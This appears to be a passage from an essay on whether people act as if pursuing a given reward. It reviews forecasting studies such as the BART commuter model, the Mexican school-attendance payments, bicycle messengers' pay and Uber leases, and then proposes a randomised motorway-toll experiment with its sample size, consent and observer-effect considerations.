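With every option included, the model forecast that 12.3% of workers would use BART, which is closer to the official forecast of 15% than to the actual 6.8%. It predicted that 7.5% would walk to a BART station, but only 0.6% did. The famous figures match the last two columns, for which Train removed the walking option and the four people who had chosen it.

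The independence of irrelevant alternatives justifies forecasting the remaining choices separately, but a planner deciding whether to build the railway would have needed the full forecast. The close match was also partly luck. Four people were 0.63% of the sample, so it contained about 635 workers, and a share of 6.2% in a sample that size has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

Train looked for the cause of the errors and found some support for three explanations. The softmax rule may treat BART and the bus as more distinct than commuters do. A version that grouped public transport together, much like nested logit, overpredicted public transport use by 22%, compared with 37% for the original. Walking to BART also seemed to have a drawback that the model left out. The walking times to bus stops were probably too short, because the planners had calculated them from a map that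 included unbuilt bus lines.

So the errors could have come from the softmax rule, the reward or the record. Train called the conclusions tentative. McFadden later wrote that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

### Publishing the forecast first

Train compared several versions of the model after the trains were running, which made it possible to favour whichever did best. When Boston changed its school choice system in 2014, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi avoided this problem by issuing their forecasts and analysis plan before families submitted their choices, in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (Pathak and Shi, 2014).

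The change removed sixteen options for a typical applicant to one kindergarten grade, added three and left nine in place. Pathak and Shi had estimated families' preferences from their earlier rankings of schools, using the softmax rule and a version of it that lets tastes vary between families. They also made forecasts with a simpler statistical rule that did not assume families were maximising anything.

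*How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (Pathak and Shi, 2017) reports that the simple rule did as well as the preference models in one of the two grades. The main problem was that the researchers also had to forecast who would apply, and their forecast was partly wrong. When they reran the models with the actual applicants, the preference models predicted better than the simple rule. Refitting the preference models to the new choices did not significantly improve their accuracy, which suggests that families' preferences had stayed much the same.

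This is good evidence for the restricted form of claim A, that people act as if pursuing a reward built from a few listed features. It provides little evidence about claim B, because nobody had told the families what to want. It also shows how to avoid mistaking a bad forecast of something else for a fault in the model of people. The researcher can publish the model with the forecast, then rerun the same model once the true conditions are known.

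### Paying for attendance at school

When a researcher randomises a payment, the people who get it should otherwise resemble those who don't. In 1997, Mexico began a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. For its evaluation, 320 villages chosen at random started early, while another 186 waited. The average family received $55 a month, about a quarter of its income.

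Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, modelled parents' decisions about having children and sending them to school or work. They fitted the model using only families in villages still waiting for payments and families in the other villages before payments began. They then forecast what the paid families would do.

None of the families in the fitted data had ever received such a payment, so Todd and Wolpin inferred its likely effect from differences in children's wages. If a child could earn 100 pesos, the family gives up 100 pesos by choosing school. A payment of 30 pesos for attending reduces this loss to 70, so it should affect attendance about as much as a fall in the child's wage to 70.

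For children aged 12 to 15, the forecast attendance rates were within one percentage point of the actual ones. Most of these children would have attended anyway, so predicting the change caused by the payment is a harder test. For girls, the model predicted a rise of 10.1 percentage points, and the measured rise was 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the method. For boys, the model predicted a similar rise, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically significant. These figures cover only families without land. In the full sample, the effect on boys was about as large as on girls, so the model's error for boys may partly reflect chance.

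The forecast relied on assumptions that the experiment could not fully check. Families in the waiting villages might have kept children in school because they expected to join the programme, although Todd and Wolpin found no strong sign of this. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, question whether parents treat a peso from the programme like a peso from a child's wages, since money may be worth more or less to a family when the child is at school. They also found that the programme drew children out of work and so raised children's wages in the paid villages, which means it changed what a child could earn as well as the family's income.

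Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) also studied the programme, by then running in cities. In *The Demand for Food of Poor Urban Mexican Households*, they found that families spent a larger share of their budget on food after joining. The families' earlier spending patterns had predicted a smaller share, because food usually takes up less of the budget as families become better off. The programme gave the money to women, so if mothers and fathers want different things, the payment may have changed whose preferences counted most. A model that gives each household one fixed reward would miss such a change.

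*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied a payment to teachers in India that was closer to a given reward. In randomly chosen schools, cameras recorded teachers' attendance, and their pay depended on it. *Monitoring Works*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that teachers missed 21% of days in 57 such schools, compared with 42% in the comparison schools. Children's test scores also rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

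The teachers got the camera and the new pay rule together, so comparing schools cannot show which one changed their behaviour. Duflo and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how teachers decide each day whether to work. The two influences can be separated because the pay for an extra day's work varied. Suppose extra pay starts only after ten days' attendance in a month. Near the end of the month, a teacher who has attended five days can no longer earn extra pay, while one who has attended twelve earns more for each further day. The camera records both, so a difference in their attendance could reflect the money.

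The two teachers may also differ in health or enthusiasm, so the model needs an assumption about how teachers vary. Duflo and colleagues concluded that teachers responded strongly to the money. Their result supports the claim that pay was one of the teachers' aims, though teachers could also have cared about the pupils, the walk to school or work at home.

### A temporary pay rise for bicycle messengers

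In studies of taxi drivers' hours, it is hard to separate the effect of higher pay from the effects of whatever else changes on a busy day. Fehr and Goette (2007), in *Do Workers Work More if Wages Are High?*, avoided this problem by randomising a four-week, 25% rise in commission among bicycle messengers in Zurich. The messengers could choose how many hours to work and how hard to ride.

The messengers worked more hours but put less effort into each hour. Their total work still rose because the extra hours outweighed the drop in effort. For example, if a messenger works 12% more hours and makes 9% more deliveries, deliveries per hour fall by nearly 3%.

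When their pay rose, messengers worked more hours but made fewer deliveries per hour. A researcher who recorded only hours would conclude that messengers work more when they can earn more, while one who recorded only deliveries per hour might conclude that higher pay makes them lazy. Fehr and Goette found that two models could explain both changes. In one, working today makes work tomorrow more tiring, so messengers who add shifts ride more slowly. In the other, messengers dislike falling short of a daily income target, as some taxi drivers may, and ease off once they reach it.

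A further experiment measured how strongly each messenger disliked losses. In the 2004 version of the paper, *Do Workers Work More When Wages Are High?*, only messengers who disliked losses more than they liked equal gains reduced their effort significantly, and those with a stronger dislike reduced it more. This favours the second model. However, the researchers could not randomise how messengers felt about losses, so the messengers who disliked them more might also have differed in some other way, such as how easily they tired.

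Neither model fits a reward based only on earnings, because such a reward leaves out even tiredness. If the researcher counts effort as part of the reward, the first model is compatible with claim B. The second is compatible only if the target is just a rule of thumb.

### A contract that should have paid

A researcher can also offer people a deal that anyone who wants only money should accept. In *Uber versus Taxi*, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021) offered random samples of Uber drivers in Boston a different pay contract. Uber normally keeps a share of each fare, but under the new contract drivers paid a fixed sum in advance, like a taxi lease, and kept the whole fare. Some offers also added a bonus to each fare.

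Suppose Uber keeps 25% of fares, but drivers can instead pay $100 a week for a lease and keep the full fare. A driver who usually takes $600 a week in fares pays Uber $150, so would gain $50 from the lease without driving more. Higher pay per trip might also make extra hours worthwhile.

Angrist and colleagues estimate that drivers work about 12% more hours when their hourly pay temporarily rises by 10%. Yet many drivers who would have gained from a cheap lease turned it down. If the given reward is money, turning it down looks like a mistake.

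There are at least two other explanations. Angrist and colleagues suggest in lecture slides from 2024 that drivers may be averse to leases, much as the messengers disliked losses. In an American Economic Association article about the study, Caldwell says that drivers value flexibility and don't want to be committed to lease payments if something goes wrong elsewhere in their lives. The driver in the example gains $50 in a normal week but loses $100 in a week without driving. Even a driver who wants only money would therefore have reason to refuse if the chance of not driving is more than one in three.

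Varying the size of the gain would help separate these explanations from random error. Under the softmax rule, a driver who cares only about money accepts half of the offers with an expected gain of zero. If drivers accept half of the offers only once the expected gain reaches $40, something about the lease puts them off as much as losing $40 would. Asking drivers in advance how much they expect to drive would show whether they and the researcher agree about the gain.

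### A proposal: a toll on the way to work

The proposed study below combines these designs to test whether commuters pursue a given reward of time and money. Its percentages are invented to show what different models would predict.

The researcher recruits 1,200 people who drive to work and can use either a motorway or a town road that takes three minutes longer. They share three months of past trips from their phones' location history, then agree to let the researcher record their future trips. On average, they have taken the motorway on 80% of mornings.

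Past trips on free roads do not show how drivers weigh money against time. The researcher therefore picks 400 drivers at random and charges them £1 to use the motorway on working mornings for eight weeks, 40 mornings in all. The study gives each driver a £40 account to cover the tolls, and drivers keep what is left. The researcher fits the models to these drivers' trips during the eight weeks and to everyone's past trips, then publishes the forecasts.

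The other 800 drivers then go into four random groups of 200:

- no toll and no information;
- accurate travel times for both roads each morning;
- a £2 toll on the motorway, paid from an £80 account;
- both the toll and the travel times.

After eight weeks the toll and the information end, and the study records trips for another four weeks.

Suppose the £1 toll reduces the motorway's share from 80% to 67%. The odds of choosing it have halved, from 4:1 to 2:1. Under the softmax rule, a £2 toll should halve them again to 1:1, so the motorway must be worth £2 a trip to these drivers. If the given reward values time at £20 an hour, the three minutes saved are worth only £1. The drivers might also value the motorway's easier driving, or they might wrongly believe it saves six minutes.

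The forecasts come from four models:

- **Given reward.** Drivers care only about time, valued at £20 an hour, and money. They know the true travel times and follow the softmax rule, with β fitted to past trips.
- **Learned reward.** Drivers know the true travel times and follow the softmax rule, but the motorway's ease is worth another £1 to them.
- **Biased planner.** Drivers care only about time and money, as in the given reward, but they think the motorway saves six minutes. They believe the travel times the study sends them.
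- **Habit.** Drivers repeat the previous morning's route 90% of the time, and otherwise choose as in the learned-reward model.

| Share of mornings on the motorway | Given reward | Learned reward | Biased planner | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Information only | 80% | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Toll only, after one week | 20% | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| Toll only, after eight weeks | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
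| Toll and information, after one week | 20% | 50% | 33% | 68% |
| One week after the toll alone ends | 80% | 80% | 80% | 63% |

The calibration group would already have refuted the given-reward model in this example, because that model predicts a 50% share under a £1 toll. Giving drivers accurate travel times then helps to show why it failed. If this reduces the motorway's share to about 67%, drivers probably wanted what the researcher assumed but had the wrong facts. Claim B would survive, but the model of the planner would need to be improved. If drivers learn the true times and keep using the motorway, the learned reward is the better explanation, and claim B is false for this reward.

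If the messages change drivers' behaviour, that would count against the learned-reward model. The biased-planner model would be in doubt if drivers read and believed the messages but behaved as before. An immediate move to 50% when the toll starts, and back to 80% when it ends, would count against habit. A slow response to both changes would count against the other three models. The explanations can also combine, since a driver may have formed a habit because of a false belief.

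The study can also test whether drivers care about the form of the payment. Half of the drivers who would have faced the toll could instead start with an empty account and receive a £2 credit each time they take the town road. On any morning when they drive to work, the difference between the roads is still £2, so someone who cares only about time and money should choose the same way. If the toll changes drivers' choices more than the credit does, they may dislike losing money already in the account. The credit must depend on the road, not the time taken, because paying for quick trips would reward speeding.

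### Sample and measures

With 20 mornings per driver and a correlation of 0.5 between the same driver's mornings, the sample-size formula used for the laboratory experiment gives 119 drivers per group to distinguish 80% from 67%, and 94 to distinguish 50% from 33%. Groups of 200 allow for drivers who drop out or change jobs.

The forecast is also uncertain. With 400 drivers in the calibration group, the forecast of 50% under a £2 toll has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The researcher should publish this margin in advance. Otherwise, critics and supporters could disagree about whether a result of 56% contradicts the forecast.

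The models should forecast each driver separately before averaging. Average motorway use of 80% could come from drivers who all take the motorway on four mornings in five, or from a group in which 60% always take it and the rest take it half the time. A £2 toll would affect these two groups very differently.

The main measure is the share of a person's morning drives to work that use the motorway. The researcher should also compare the probabilities each model gave to the recorded choices. The messengers' response shows why the study should record other changes too, since drivers might leave earlier, share a car or work from home. Staying at home saves them £2 under the toll but not under the credit.

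### Recording what drivers knew

Before the study and at the end of each stage, the researcher should ask drivers how long they think each road takes. The biased-planner model predicts that drivers will put the difference at about six minutes, and closer to three after they receive the information. The researcher could then use each driver's stated belief to predict their response, instead of choosing a belief afterwards to fit the behaviour.

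The study should also record what the driver could see before leaving, including any accident reports and the route suggested by a navigation app. On a random tenth of days, researchers could briefly ask the driver after work whether they knew about the toll that morning and whether they stopped on the way to work. The answer about stops would identify errands such as a school run.

The groups without travel times should also get a morning message, perhaps about the weather. Otherwise, a change in the information groups could come from a daily reminder to think about the journey rather than from the travel times. No message should arrive while someone is driving.

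### Consent and the effect of being observed

Location records can reveal where people live, worship and receive medical treatment, so the researcher needs explicit consent before collecting them. Drivers should know what the researcher will record, who will see it, how the payments work and that they can leave at any time without losing money already earned. The researcher can withhold the predictions until the end, but should tell drivers about this in advance. Once the software has identified the route, stop and travel time, it can delete the detailed location record.

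A toll may also affect people outside the study by sending cars past homes and schools, so the researcher should exclude unsuitable roads and keep the number of participants on each route small. Keeping the numbers small also protects the forecast, because the motorway would become faster for everyone if enough drivers left it, just as the Mexican programme raised wages for the children who kept working.

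People who agree to share their location may differ from those who refuse. They may have simpler journeys or need the money more. The researcher should report how many people declined and compare the two groups using whatever information those who declined will give. Otherwise, a successful forecast would apply only to the kind of person who joins such studies.

Participants may also change their behaviour because someone is watching, as the teachers may have done in front of the cameras. A driver might avoid a detour that looks foolish, or switch roads after inferring from the toll that the researcher wants them to. The study records all four groups in the same way, so the effect of being watched should largely cancel out when the researcher compares them, unless being watched makes people more responsive to the toll.

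The trips from before recruitment provide a partial check, because drivers did not yet know about the study. If the motorway's share of trips changes as soon as drivers join, before any toll or information is introduced, being observed has probably affected their choices. The researcher should then fit the models to the earlier trips, refit them to the later ones, and report how much the forecasts change.
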